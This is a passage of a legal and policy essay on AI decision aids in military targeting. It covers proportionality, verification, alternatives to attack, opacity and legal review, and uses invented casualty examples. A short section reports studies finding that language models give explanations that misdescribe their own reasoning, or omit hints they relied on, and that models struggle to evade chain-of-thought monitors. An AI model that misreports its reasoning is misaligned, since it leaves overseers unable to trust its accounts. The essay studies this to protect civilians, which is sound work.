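American planners already have suitable questions. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* quotes a manual that instructs commanders to explain how hitting a target would affect the adversary's capability and how they expect the adversary to react to the loss. Before other agencies review a target, its file should also contain an intelligence gain/loss statement, which compares the benefit of an attack with the intelligence that would be lost. For example, an attacker who is listening to a command post's radio would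 lose that source by destroying the post.

An aid could draft answers to these questions about military advantage, but the answers need dates, sources and ranges, just as the casualty forecast does. Otherwise the commander would be comparing a range of expected deaths with an unqualified claim that the strike will "cripple enemy artillery", which could bias the decision towards attack.

### Doubt about the building comes before the weighing

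The commander may still doubt that the building is a command post. A planner might be tempted to account for that doubt by discounting the military advantage. Based on the flag alone, the building has a 14% chance of being military, so the planner would compare 14% of the advantage with three deaths.

This would allow an attack on very weak evidence if the supposed target were valuable enough. If a building had a 14% chance of housing a division's headquarters, 14% of the advantage could still seem to outweigh three deaths, even though the building is probably civilian. The rule of distinction does not allow this, because a house whose status is in doubt must be presumed civilian however important the supposed target is.

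The calculation would also use the wrong number of deaths. In the 2015 worksheet, the target gets its own line only if both civilians and the military use it. For a building that analysts believe to be purely military, they count the people around it and any known human shields, but not the other people inside. If the flagged building is a home for six, the forecast of 3 deaths leaves those six out. Among 100 buildings with a 14% chance of being military, about 86 would be civilian, and with six residents each they would hold about 516 people whom the analysts had not counted. Similarly, analysts who mistook a school for a barracks would have had no line for its pupils.

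The American method rightly requires analysts to stop if the target has not been positively identified, before they estimate any casualties. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. But the analysts only confirm that someone else has made the identification, and a careful casualty estimate will not reveal whether that person was wrong. An aid should therefore withhold its casualty forecast, or mark it as conditional, until a person has concluded that the building is military and recorded why.

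Some doubt usually remains after a commander concludes that a building is a lawful target. Suppose further checks raise the chance that the building is military to 90%, and the commander reasonably decides that it is. The remaining 10% chance that six residents are inside adds 0.6 to the expected number of deaths, if the attack would kill them all. It also reduces the expected military advantage by a tenth. A careful commander can take both into account, as long as the doubt counts only against the attack and weighing it never replaces the decision that the building is a lawful target.

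### Forecasts, verdicts and the case for numbers

An aid could go further and tell the commander whether the harm would be excessive. Taylor Woodcock, a legal researcher, separates aids that supply information, such as an estimate of how many civilians are in an area, from aids that recommend a conclusion, such as whether an attack there would be proportionate. According to the Asser Institute (2023), she finds AI unfit to judge proportionality, above all because doing so requires weighing human lives against military gain.

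She argues in part that a model judges a new attack by patterns in its training data, while the law requires a judgment on the facts of that attack. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because an aid built on a language model can read the file on a particular building and consider details that no earlier case contained. But a model trained on past decisions would learn what armed forces accept, which may differ from what the law permits. Courts have ruled on very few attacks, so most of the model's examples would be attacks that commanders had approved.

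The rest of her argument does not depend on the technology. Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so anyone who decides how many civilian deaths are acceptable to silence two batteries for half a day makes a moral choice and should have to answer for it. A better model would not remove that choice, and might make it harder to see who made it.

Woodcock accepts information aids more readily, but warns that they also shape the decision by selecting what the commander sees. Designers can easily blur the line between these aids and ones that give a verdict. If an aid shows "3 deaths" in green because the figure is below a limit, a busy officer may read the colour as permission, and the display then functions as a verdict even if its designers call it information.

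Dorsey objects more broadly to reliance on numbers. She traces the habit to the Vietnam War, when American officials used a computerised system to score how secure each hamlet was. The scores depended on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports, and they left out much of what was happening. Critics named a wider error after Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, in which officials act on what they can measure and treat everything else as unimportant. Dorsey fears that AI aids will extend this habit. A first estimate of deaths may anchor the commander, whose later judgments then stay close to it even when new facts point elsewhere. She also worries that commanders will treat civilian deaths as something to justify when they should first try to avoid them.

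Her history shows that institutions can mistake a measurement for the thing they wanted to measure, but not that commanders would judge better without a forecast. Her own proposal to compare expected harm with actual harm also requires measurement, so her objection is much stronger against treating a number as the decision than against using it as evidence.

Defenders of quantification expect it to make the law clearer. Vestner sees AI pushing armed forces to put a number on doubt, and expects the same pressure to make the proportionality rule more objective. Two commanders with the same facts might then be less likely to reach opposite answers, and investigators could compare a stated forecast with the outcome, whereas the word "excessive" alone gives them little to check.

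Vestner's argument is mainly a prediction about how the law will develop, and a more objective rule could still be a bad one. A force could decide that disabling a battery always justifies up to ten civilian deaths. Every commander would then apply the rule consistently, but the number ten would be a policy choice, not a fact established by the aid. Defenders have a stronger case for forecasts of harm, because these can be checked against what happens, whereas no later observation can show that disabling the battery justified ten deaths.

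### When one score decides

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates what the critics object to. In its hypothetical case, planners want to disable a coastal city's air-defence network with a cyberattack so that aircraft can get through for an hour. The attack could also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping. A human planner and an AI agent have one hour to assess together whether the attack is proportionate.

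The model represents the team by six quantities, including the human's expertise, the AI's competence, the human's trust in the AI, and the AI's authority. Each has a starting value, such as 0.40 for trust and 0.20 for authority, and changes according to an equation. Authority rises with trust and shared awareness of the situation, and falls with uncertainty. Its initial rate of change is:

(0.45 × trust of 0.40) + (0.35 × shared awareness of 0.25) − (0.25 × uncertainty of 0.35) = 0.18

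The model calculates expected military advantage, collateral damage and a single proportionality score from the changing quantities. The score is positive for only 44% of the planning window. Maathuis and Cools treat this as a failure to meet the legal standard, so the team must delay the attack, change the plan or abandon it.

The result is cautious for a strange reason. Military advantage in the model depends partly on how much authority the AI has, so when trust collapses and the AI loses authority, the calculated advantage falls below zero. But the aircraft would still benefit if the network went down, and legally, the advantage depends on what the attack would gain, not on how much the planners trust their software. Less help from the AI might make the attack less likely to succeed, and that would be a reason to expect a smaller advantage.

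This is weak evidence about real targeting. The researchers chose the starting values and equations and used no field data. They were studying how people and AI adapt to each other, and did not test a tool that any military uses. Better equations might remove the odd link between authority and advantage, but the single score would still be a problem. A commander who saw only that it had turned negative could not tell whether to protect the hospital's data links, find another way past the air defences or give the AI more authority.

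## Other options, including not attacking

A commander who has a forecast of three civilian deaths can consider whether the attack would be excessive. The forecast doesn't show whether those deaths are avoidable, because that depends on what would happen if the commander used another weapon, hit another target or waited. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to consider such alternatives, which they cannot do if the aid gives them only one recommendation.

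### Duties that require a comparison

Nobody can know that a plan minimises civilian harm without comparing it with another plan, so the duty in Article 57(2)(a)(ii) to choose suitable means and methods is a duty to compare. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, gives examples that show how broad this duty is. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in German-occupied countries at times when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to attack city bridges lengthwise, in the hope that stray bombs would fall in the river and not on houses.

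Lawyers disagree about how far the duty governs the choice of weapon. Most of the writers Quéguiner surveys leave that choice to the attacker, provided the harm is not excessive. He argues that a state need not buy precision weapons but must use those it has whenever practically possible. His reading fits the text better, because Article 57 lists minimising harm and avoiding excessive harm as separate duties.

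Article 57(3) also requires a comparison, because an attacker who can choose between several targets that offer a similar military advantage must choose the one where an attack is expected to least endanger civilians and civilian objects. Quéguiner gives the example of an army that could cut enemy communications by bombing either a telephone exchange in a city or the transmission lines far outside it.

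The United States accepts a narrower version. Just Security's *The Updated DoD Law of War Manual* explains that, under a 2016 update to the manual, commanders are to choose the target least dangerous to civilians "provided that all other factors are equal". The manual's example is a railway that an attacker could disable at a station near civilians or along the empty track. If attacking the track would take more aircraft, expose them to more enemy fire or do less thorough damage, the factors are not equal and the rule does not apply.

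The difference could matter for the flagged building. Suppose the command post communicates with its artillery through a radio mast on an uninhabited hill. Destroying the mast would disrupt the guns for five hours, and destroying the post would disrupt them for six to twelve. A commander applying the Protocol could reasonably call these advantages similar and would then have to attack the mast instead. An American commander could call them unequal and attack the post, if that attack was otherwise lawful. Both commanders would need to know about the mast to apply their rule.

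To decide whether circumstances permit an advance warning (Article 57(2)(c)), a commander has to compare an announced attack with a surprise one. Quéguiner points out that modern codifications and many military manuals still include the duty to warn, in answer to some writers who think air power has made warnings obsolete. A warning puts the attacker at little disadvantage when the target is a bridge. It could spoil an attack on a command post by giving the staff time to leave, although their leaving would interrupt the post's work.

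The duty to cancel or suspend an attack, in Article 57(2)(b), requires people to compare the current facts with those at the time of approval. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft had attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia several times when planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces rarely travelled in such large groups. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. The convoy turned out to include both military and civilian vehicles, and NATO called off the remaining attacks. Quéguiner thinks the planners were right to stop but should have had those doubts before the first wave. The duty also binds the people who carry out an attack. In the same campaign, a pilot noticed a church beside his target after releasing a guided bomb, and he steered the bomb into the woods.

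### Four ways to deal with the flagged building

Suppose it is two in the afternoon and one informant has reported officers in the building, so the chance that it is military is 56%. Since the earlier worksheet, the neighbouring workshop has closed, and the family next door now sleeps in a shelter. All the figures below are invented.

| Option | Expected civilian deaths if it is a command post | Expected civilian deaths if it is a home for six | Chance that it is military | Military cost |
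|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 3 | 5 | 56% | None |
| Strike at 22:00 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 56% | Eight more hours of artillery fire; the staff may move |
| Strike now with a smaller weapon | 1 | 3 | 56% | 95% chance of disabling the post, down from 98% |
| Wait until 18:00 for an independent report | None while waiting | None while waiting | 91% with the report, 22% without it | Four more hours of artillery fire; the staff may move |

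The usual forecast is in the column for a command post, where striking at night looks best. If the building is a home, striking at night is the worst option, because all six residents are asleep there at ten, while only two are in during the afternoon. An aid that ranked the options by the usual forecast would therefore recommend striking when mistaking a home for a command post would endanger the most residents.

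Waiting for the report could also lower the commander's confidence in the target. If an informant has had a fair chance to look and no report arrives, the probability that the building is military falls to 22%. A force that attacked all 269 buildings in the town with a flag and one report would hit 119 civilian buildings. If it waited and attacked only those with a second report, it would hit 12 civilian buildings and leave about 30 military ones unattacked.

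The options can also be combined. If the report arrives at six, the commander could still wait until ten and use the smaller weapon. An aid that presents the four rows as mutually exclusive may hide the best plan.

| Comparison | What Article 57 requires | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now or wait for the report | Do everything feasible to verify the target | How certain is certain enough, and how much enemy fire makes waiting unfeasible |
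| Larger or smaller weapon, day or night | Take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm | How much effectiveness to give up, or extra risk to accept for one's own troops |
| Command post or radio mast | Choose the less dangerous target if the advantage is similar | How close "similar" is, and whether the rule binds states outside the Protocol |
| With or without a warning | Warn unless circumstances do not permit it | How great a loss of surprise excuses silence |
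| Attack or hold back | Hold back if the target is not military or the harm would be excessive | Whether to attack a lawful target at all |

The commander has to address verification first, since a smaller bomb does not make a doubtful house a lawful target. Quéguiner writes that bombing on mere suspicion violates the rule of distinction. At 56%, with a report due in four hours, the case for waiting is strong unless the artillery is doing serious damage in the meantime. But the law does not demand 91%. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) reject a particular threshold of certainty, arguing that it does not reflect how forces choose targets.

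These comparisons concern danger to civilians. A separate dispute is whether a commander must also spare enemy fighters where possible, for instance by capturing the staff of the post. *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* (Corn, Blank and colleagues, 2013) denies that such a rule exists.

### How an aid narrows the choice

An aid could generate every option in the table and still show the commander only one. Suppose it combines five weapons, six starting times and two directions of approach into 60 plans. A planner has limited it to attacks that can begin within 30 minutes, which removes 50 plans, including every night strike. It then drops four plans that exceed a limit of five expected deaths. It ranks the remaining six by their chance of disabling the post and displays only the top one, the strike with three expected deaths and a 98% chance of success.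 The smaller weapon, with one expected death and a 95% chance of success, ranks lower, so the commander never sees it.

The aid has treated civilian harm as a limit. Among plans within that limit, a slightly better chance of success moves a plan up the list, but saving two more lives does not. That ranking conflicts with the duty to minimise harm, even if every plan on the list would satisfy the proportionality rule. The planner asked for ways to attack the building, so the aid never looked for other targets, and the radio mast is not on the list.

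Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, calls this problem a "triage trap", in which the software removes the other options before the person starts to choose. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) distinguishes it from automation bias, where the person can at least see the other options. He contrasts it with the American Patriot missile crews who helped shoot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Those crews trusted the automated classification despite having contrary observations in front of them.

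Training officers to be sceptical may help them reject a bad recommendation, but it will not tell them that a smaller weapon was available. Three of Talbert's proposed safeguards also come too late to reveal other options, because they help people examine an option they can already see. He would separate the person who finds a target from the one who authorises the attack, hide the confidence score until an analyst has recorded a first judgment, and require a one-sentence reason before a strike. Talbert recognises this limit and says doctrine must also require systems to show competing explanations, alternative targets or uncertainty, even when this takes longer.

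His evidence is limited, consisting mainly of contested reports about Lavender and a training exercise in which he played the enemy. An AI system in the exercise was monitoring a hotel's cameras when a man left by a side exit, with his head lowered and wearing a simple disguise. The system gave that camera a low priority. After another sensor suggested the man had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. The analyst could correct the mistake only because the footage still existed, so a force should keep whatever its software filters out. The exercise cannot show how often aids hide a better option in real targeting.

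For the flagged building, a short summary could show how the software filtered the plans: "The software considered 60 plans. It removed 50 because they start more than 30 minutes from now, and 4 because they exceed five expected deaths. Six remain. It did not search for other targets." The commander could then ask why the limit was 30 minutes. If the aircraft must leave by then, the later plans may not be feasible. If a planner chose 30 minutes to keep the process moving, the software has discarded lawful and perhaps safer plans for convenience. The summary should separate plans that the force cannot carry out from plans that someone's settings ruled out.

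The commander also needs to know what new information would change the recommendation. The aid might list the absence of a second report at 18:00, people returning to the workshop, or staff cars leaving the building. The list helps the commander decide where to point a drone. It also helps the aircrew meet their own duty to suspend the attack, because they know what to look for on the way.

How easily an operator can reach the other options matters as much as what the aid shows. Talbert points out that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, people will tend to approve.

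### Too many options to read

Commanders may object that long lists of alternatives would slow them down when delay is dangerous. Just Security's commentary on the American manual similarly warns that a duty to consider "endless operational alternatives" could become onerous, and that commanders might face prosecution for missing one.

Drawing up alternatives used to take much of the time, but AI has largely removed that delay. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which human staff and AI tools planned attacks in simulated battles. In the second experiment, staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans had subtle flaws, such as using the wrong sensor for the weather. The tools in the third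 experiment did much better. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tools' options were viable, compared with 48% of the options people produced, which typically took them 19 minutes.

"Viable" here means that a plan would work tactically. The factors an Air Force colonel listed to Henley include fuel, timing and routes, but not harm to civilians. The experiments therefore show that software can supply alternatives quickly, but not whether it would supply the ones Article 57 calls for.

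The objection is much stronger when it concerns reading the options. U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in the second experiment two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 30 seconds per solution, an officer would need two and a half hours to read the roughly 300 solutions to one problem. More options also bring more chances of error. If 70% of a tool's plans are valid, as the Air Force found in one case, and errors are independent, the chance that four displayed plans are all valid is only 24%. If 97% are valid, the chance is 89%. Showing only one plan would not solve this, because a plan from the 70% tool would still be wrong three times in ten.

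A commander seldom needs 300 plans, since most differ in ways that do not matter to the law. For the flagged building, four entries would be enough: the recommended plan, the feasible plan with the least expected harm to civilians, the best way to reduce doubt before attacking, and not attacking. The aid could keep the rest available through its summary of what it excluded. Choosing these four also filters the options, but a force can set the selection rule in advance and test whether the aid follows it. Experiments on whether people decide better with several options than with one should inform how many the aid shows.

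The law already limits the search for alternatives to what is feasible, which answers much of the worry that the search could be endless. But what is feasible changes with technology. A force whose software can produce 300 plans in three minutes will struggle to argue that considering a second plan was not feasible.

Some targets appear suddenly and leave almost no time to compare options. Quéguiner accepts that forces may then use a faster analysis based on criteria they set beforehand, provided it still allows practical precautions. Staff could decide before an operation that the aid must always check for a smaller weapon and a less dangerous time to attack, so that the commander sees the result without having to ask. Talbert would relax some safeguards in missile defence, where seconds matter. A fixed target such as a building rarely justifies the same haste.

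### Lawful targets that nobody has to attack

Suppose the report arrives, the building is a command post, and the expected harm is not excessive. Under the law of armed conflict, the commander may attack but does not have to. Armed forces have often left lawful targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not attack them all.

In an article in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), law professors Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that targeting aids are eroding this restraint. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) illustrates the argument with a human-led process that might find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that could find 50 in a day. Over a year, the AI system would find 18,250. If a force attacked them all, and each attack killed one civilian on average,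 the deaths would rise from 100 to 18,250. Each attack could still be lawful, because the proportionality rule compares harm and advantage for each attack separately and sets no limit on total harm.

This concern would remain even if the aid never made a mistake. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) makes a related case against autonomous weapons, opposing them even if they followed the rules better than people do. A person can decide to spare someone whom the law allows them to kill, and the paper treats that capacity as central to the regulation of war. An aid leaves the choice with a person, but if its screen lists only ways to attack, holding back looks like a failure to finish the task. Listing "do not attack" beside the other options, with its likely military consequences, would at least present it as a decision that a commander can make and defend.

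Shereshevsky describes two possible changes to the proportionality rule for attacks that use targeting aids. States could presume an attack illegal if the civilian harm exceeded a fixed level, or allow such attacks only against high-value targets. He admits that deciding what counts as high value would be difficult. The changes might also encourage defenders to place more of their troops and equipment among civilians, since more of those forces would then be illegal to attack.

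A fixed threshold of harm would do little about the problem that he and Shany identify. If the threshold were five deaths, all 18,250 attacks in the illustration would pass, because each kills one person on average. Limiting attacks to high-value targets fits their argument better because it would shrink the list of targets. Both proposals also depend on knowing which attacks used an aid, which the US military could not establish for particular strikes in 2024.

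Shereshevsky calls the restraint argument theoretical. He does not know whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without targeting aids, or would attack as widely as their staffs could manage. A longer list of targets could protect civilians if commanders used it to choose the radio mast on the empty hill instead of the command post. That depends on whether a force treats the list as a set of options or as a quota, and better software cannot determine which.

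## Reasons for a recommendation and the system's known limits

A commander who has seen the alternatives may still ask why the aid flagged this building. The screen could show three different answers, and people call all of them explanations.

| What the screen could show | Example for the flagged building (invented) | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A drone image shows two rooftop antennas; an informant saw officers inside | Verifying the target |
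| The model's workings | The antennas contributed 60% of the score, night-time traffic 25% | Finding faults in the software |
| Known limits | The aid often mistakes bus depots for command posts | Deciding how far to trust the flag and what to check |

A commander needs the evidence and the system's known limits to make the legal judgments. Other intelligence can confirm or refute the presence of antennas and officers at the building. The 60% figure describes the software, so it does not help the commander decide whether a headquarters staff is inside. It can show that the flag and the drone image both depend on the same antennas, but it mostly helps engineers before an attack and investigators afterwards.

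### Foresight and opaque systems

A system is opaque when people can see its inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. Kwik and Van Engers (2021) argue in *Algorithmic fog of war* that using a fully opaque system could violate the law of armed conflict, although no treaty bans such systems. The proportionality rule requires a commander to estimate the civilian harm and military advantage to expect from an attack, which is impossible if the commander cannot predict what the weapon will do. A commander who doesn't know how bad weather or a crowd affects the weapon also cannot tell which precautions would help.

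A commander needs "a reasonable understanding of how the capability will work" in the situation at hand, including how enemy countermeasures might affect it, but is not expected to study the model. Few commanders have the technical knowledge, nobody can carry out a full analysis while lives are at stake, and troops cannot safely rewrite an algorithm in the field. Developers should interpret the model during design and testing, then pass on what they learn as instructions and restrictions.

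Interpretation is also useful after an attack. If investigators cannot find out why a system failed, they cannot correct the same fault in other copies of it. Users of an opaque system might also escape blame by claiming that they could not have foreseen the result.

Kwik and Van Engers wrote mainly about machines that move and fire, and they explicitly excluded digital systems that only support decisions. Their argument applies only partly to targeting aids. A commander has to predict whom an autonomous weapon will attack, but an aid's unpredictable output does no harm if a person catches the mistake. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) give the example of an opaque system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. An operator watches the video, sees no weapon and takes no further action, without needing to know why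 the system was wrong.

A person can check the video for a weapon because it would be visible there. If the aid flags a building as a headquarters, the staff inside are not visible, so the commander can check the flag only against other evidence. Evidence for a recommendation also doesn't reveal what the aid has missed. If the aid's map omits a clinic next door, the casualty forecast will omit its patients, and the commander will see no entry for the clinic to question. The commander therefore needs to know beforehand what kinds of building the aid tends to miss. For this reason, the demand for a reasonable understanding of the system applies most strongly where people cannot easily check its output.

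### Whether a good test record is enough

Some people think an accurate system needs no explanation. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without understanding how it relieved pain, because they had good evidence that it did. By the same reasoning, an armed force that chose a less accurate aid because people could understand it might kill more civilians. The law partly supports this view. Kwik and Van Engers accept that the law does not require perfect accuracy, and they cite the view that an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful.

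A test record is good evidence only for conditions like those in the test. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, warns that without a sound technical explanation, a system's success at telling combatants from civilians "may be more luck than judgement". Suppose every command post in the test images had a diesel generator beside it, and the model learned to identify command posts by their generators. It would do very well in the test, but in a town with power cuts it would flag hospitals that were running on generators. An engineer who could see how much the generators affected the model's output might find the fault before anyone used the aid.

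This problem is worse in war than in medicine. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) point out in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that developers can hardly collect data covering every aspect of a battlefield, and that simulations cannot fully reproduce one. They consider models unsuitable for military decisions if nobody can question the models' reasoning. Human Rights Watch adds that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, so the battlefield has become a testing ground. The argument from aspirin fails for a targeting aid that has not had the equivalent of clinical trials.

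Accuracy and explanation also conflict less than this debate suggests. A force can show the images and reports behind a flag, and list the aid's known failures, without making the model less accurate. It may have to give up some accuracy only if it wants a simpler model whose workings people can follow. Even then, the force should compare the two models' results after people have checked the flags.

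Suppose 90 of every 100 flags from an opaque model are right, compared with 80 of every 100 from a simpler one. If seeing how the simpler model works lets analysts reject 15 of its 20 wrong flags and none of the right ones, 80 of the remaining 85 are right, or 94%. If they reject only five of the wrong flags, 84% of the remaining flags are right, and the opaque model is better even if analysts catch none of its mistakes. Experiments are needed to find out which result is more realistic, because it depends on how people respond to explanations.

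### Experience with an opaque system

Wood and Rebera propose relying more on the commander's practical judgment. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who learns from experience what the animal is likely to do and notices when something is wrong. Training should therefore help soldiers learn how a system behaves, including the signs that it is near its limits.

Wood and Rebera recommend leaving an opaque system switched off by default. A commander should turn to it only when she expects to exhaust her capacity for sound judgment without it, and should first look for a more transparent system or a colleague who could take on some of the work. She should not use it without at least a basic understanding of the mistakes it might make and how serious they could be. Wood and Rebera present this advice as a complement to technical explanations and institutional rules.

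The argument that commanders must know a system's likely mistakes is persuasive, and it supports giving them a notice of the system's limits. The comparison with an animal handler is weaker for targeting, because a handler soon finds out whether a dog has found anything, while an attacker may never learn what a building was. A commander could therefore use an aid for months and grow more confident in it without getting better at judging it. Developers may also retrain the model within weeks, as Wood and Rebera acknowledge, so experience with one version may not apply to the next.

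Their rule for when to use an opaque system has another drawback. They imagine a person's capacity for judgment on a scale from 100 down to 0, and argue that someone who has delegated tasks to an opaque system should finish the day close to 0, because otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. But a commander close to 0 will struggle to question a recommended target. A force using a targeting aid should keep some capacity in reserve for checking what the aid produces.

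### When the stated reason is not the real one

An explanation can be convincing and still misdescribe what the model did. When software classifies an image, engineers often use a second program to highlight the parts that seem to have influenced the result. Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these programs in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing what a model had learned with random values. The highlights should have changed completely, but with some programs they barely changed, because those programs were largely tracing edges in the image. A commander might therefore see a highlighted antenna even if the model had learned nothing about antennas.

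Language models can explain their answers fluently, which makes the problem harder to notice. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one.

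In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

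An old database label could influence a targeting aid in the same way. The aid might classify the building as a command post because of the label, then cite antennas and traffic as its reasons. The explanation would not mention that the label was decisive, so a commander who read it would ask about the antennas instead of how old the label was.

Written reasoning is more reliable when a model cannot do the task without it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models struggled to hide what they were doing on such tasks. A step-by-step comparison of conflicting reports therefore deserves more trust than a paragraph added to an instant classification. All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so a force has to test the model it uses. For example, it could digitally remove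 the antennas from an image and check whether the score falls. If the score stays at 0.94, the antennas were not decisive, even if the written explanation cites them as the reason.

The evidence for a recommendation can be true even if the model's explanation of how it reached that recommendation is wrong. If reliable sources place a headquarters staff in the building, the commander may rely on them even if the model flagged the building because of an old label. An aid should therefore link each factual claim to the image or report behind it, so that someone can check the claim. It should display the model's explanation of its own reasoning separately and mark it as unverified. Otherwise the commander may mistake a well-written explanation for additional evidence.

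### The Patriot shootdowns and what a limits notice needs

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. Kwik and Van Engers treat this as a failure to tell operators about a system's weaknesses. Designers had given too little attention to finding where the system could go wrong, so the operators did not know about weaknesses they might have guarded against. An inquiry by Britain's Ministry of Defence found that Patriot had classified one of the aircraft, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, using criteria much broader than the threat from Iraq required.

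*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) puts more weight on how the US Army used the Patriot missile system. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics faulted the training for relying on rote drills. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also encouraged crews to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken identification. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a series of human and machine failures, including displays and software that did not suit the mission.

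These accounts fit together. A crew that knew Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile would have had a reason to hesitate, but it would also have needed the training and time to do something about it. A limits notice should therefore include what to do next. For the flagged building, it might contain these invented entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tested on | 4,000 buildings in two desert cities, using clear images less than a week old |
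| Not tested on | Images with smoke or snow; buildings above four storeys |
| Known false flags | Bus depots and clinics with rooftop antennas |
| Known omissions | Basement shelters; schools in converted houses |
| Enemy deception | Dummy antennas raised scores in an exercise |
| Last change | Model updated nine days ago; testers have repeated half the tests |
| This building | Outside tested conditions, because smoke covers a third of the image |
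| Action | Do not rely on the score; obtain a new image or an independent source |

The last two rows should appear beside the recommendation, because a manual's warning about smoke is of little use to a commander who doesn't know that this image contains smoke. The other rows can be one click away, and staff can study them before an operation.

Software can produce the alert by checking simple conditions, such as the age of the image and the type of building, and by measuring how much the case differs from the test examples. In some cases it should withhold the recommendation. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) classifies 361 similar requirements for other machines, drawn from 14 sources that include standards from NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration. It gives as an example of good decision support an aid that explains its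 suggestions and notifies people when it lacks the data to make one.

The absence of an alert doesn't mean that a recommendation is right. A school that looks like a barracks may not register as unfamiliar, so the software may give no alert. An enemy can exploit this. Buchan describes how someone might alter a school bus so that a system classifies it as a military vehicle. The force should therefore test the alert too, measuring how many unfamiliar cases it misses and how often it gives a false alarm.

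The date of the last change matters because an update can introduce new failures. Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 Max airliner to help keep it stable, but did not communicate the change well to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Kahn and colleagues use the case to argue for clear communication whenever a system changes.

### Legal review before use

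Developers' findings could reach commanders through a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers can approve a system with conditions. In one of Buchan's examples, an armed autonomous vehicle distinguishes well between combatants and civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in suitable circumstances. A reviewer could similarly forbid attacks based on a targeting aid's analysis of smoky images.

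States and lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers targeting aids. Buchan argues that some aids are "means of warfare", which he takes to include equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. On this view, Israel's Lavender and Gospel need a review because they help to find targets, even though people make the final decision, while software that only maps terrain does not need one. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, as a matter of policy, and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel also conducts reviews without accepting that Article 36 binds it. Buchan cites a 2019 count in which fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons.

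Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, find no global consensus on the question. They discuss four criteria that the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska proposes for deciding which aids need a review:

- whether the aid could make it harder for a state to comply with the law;
- whether it is integral to military decisions;
- whether it supplies intelligence that people can act on, and does more than present information;
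- whether its designers intend it to contribute to effects on the battlefield, and it is able to.

The aid in the invented example meets all four. Trabucco and Larsen reply that armed forces could address many of Klonowska's concerns through the testing they do when they buy software, and that this testing could include a legal review designed for systems that are not weapons.

That legal review would have to be mandatory, because ordinary acceptance tests check only whether software does what the buyer ordered. They would not reveal that the order itself used too broad a definition of a military target. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recommend asking which of a system's functions international law regulates, and then checking whether the system can comply with those rules. Under this approach,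 an aid that proposes targets would clearly need a review, whether or not lawyers call it a means of warfare.

Even a thorough review cannot prevent misuse. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass an Article 36 review, because the main problem is how a force uses them, especially how many targets they generate and how fast people process those targets. A system's purpose can also change, as when operators adapted Project Maven's video tool for targeting. A review of the original tool would not have covered the new use.

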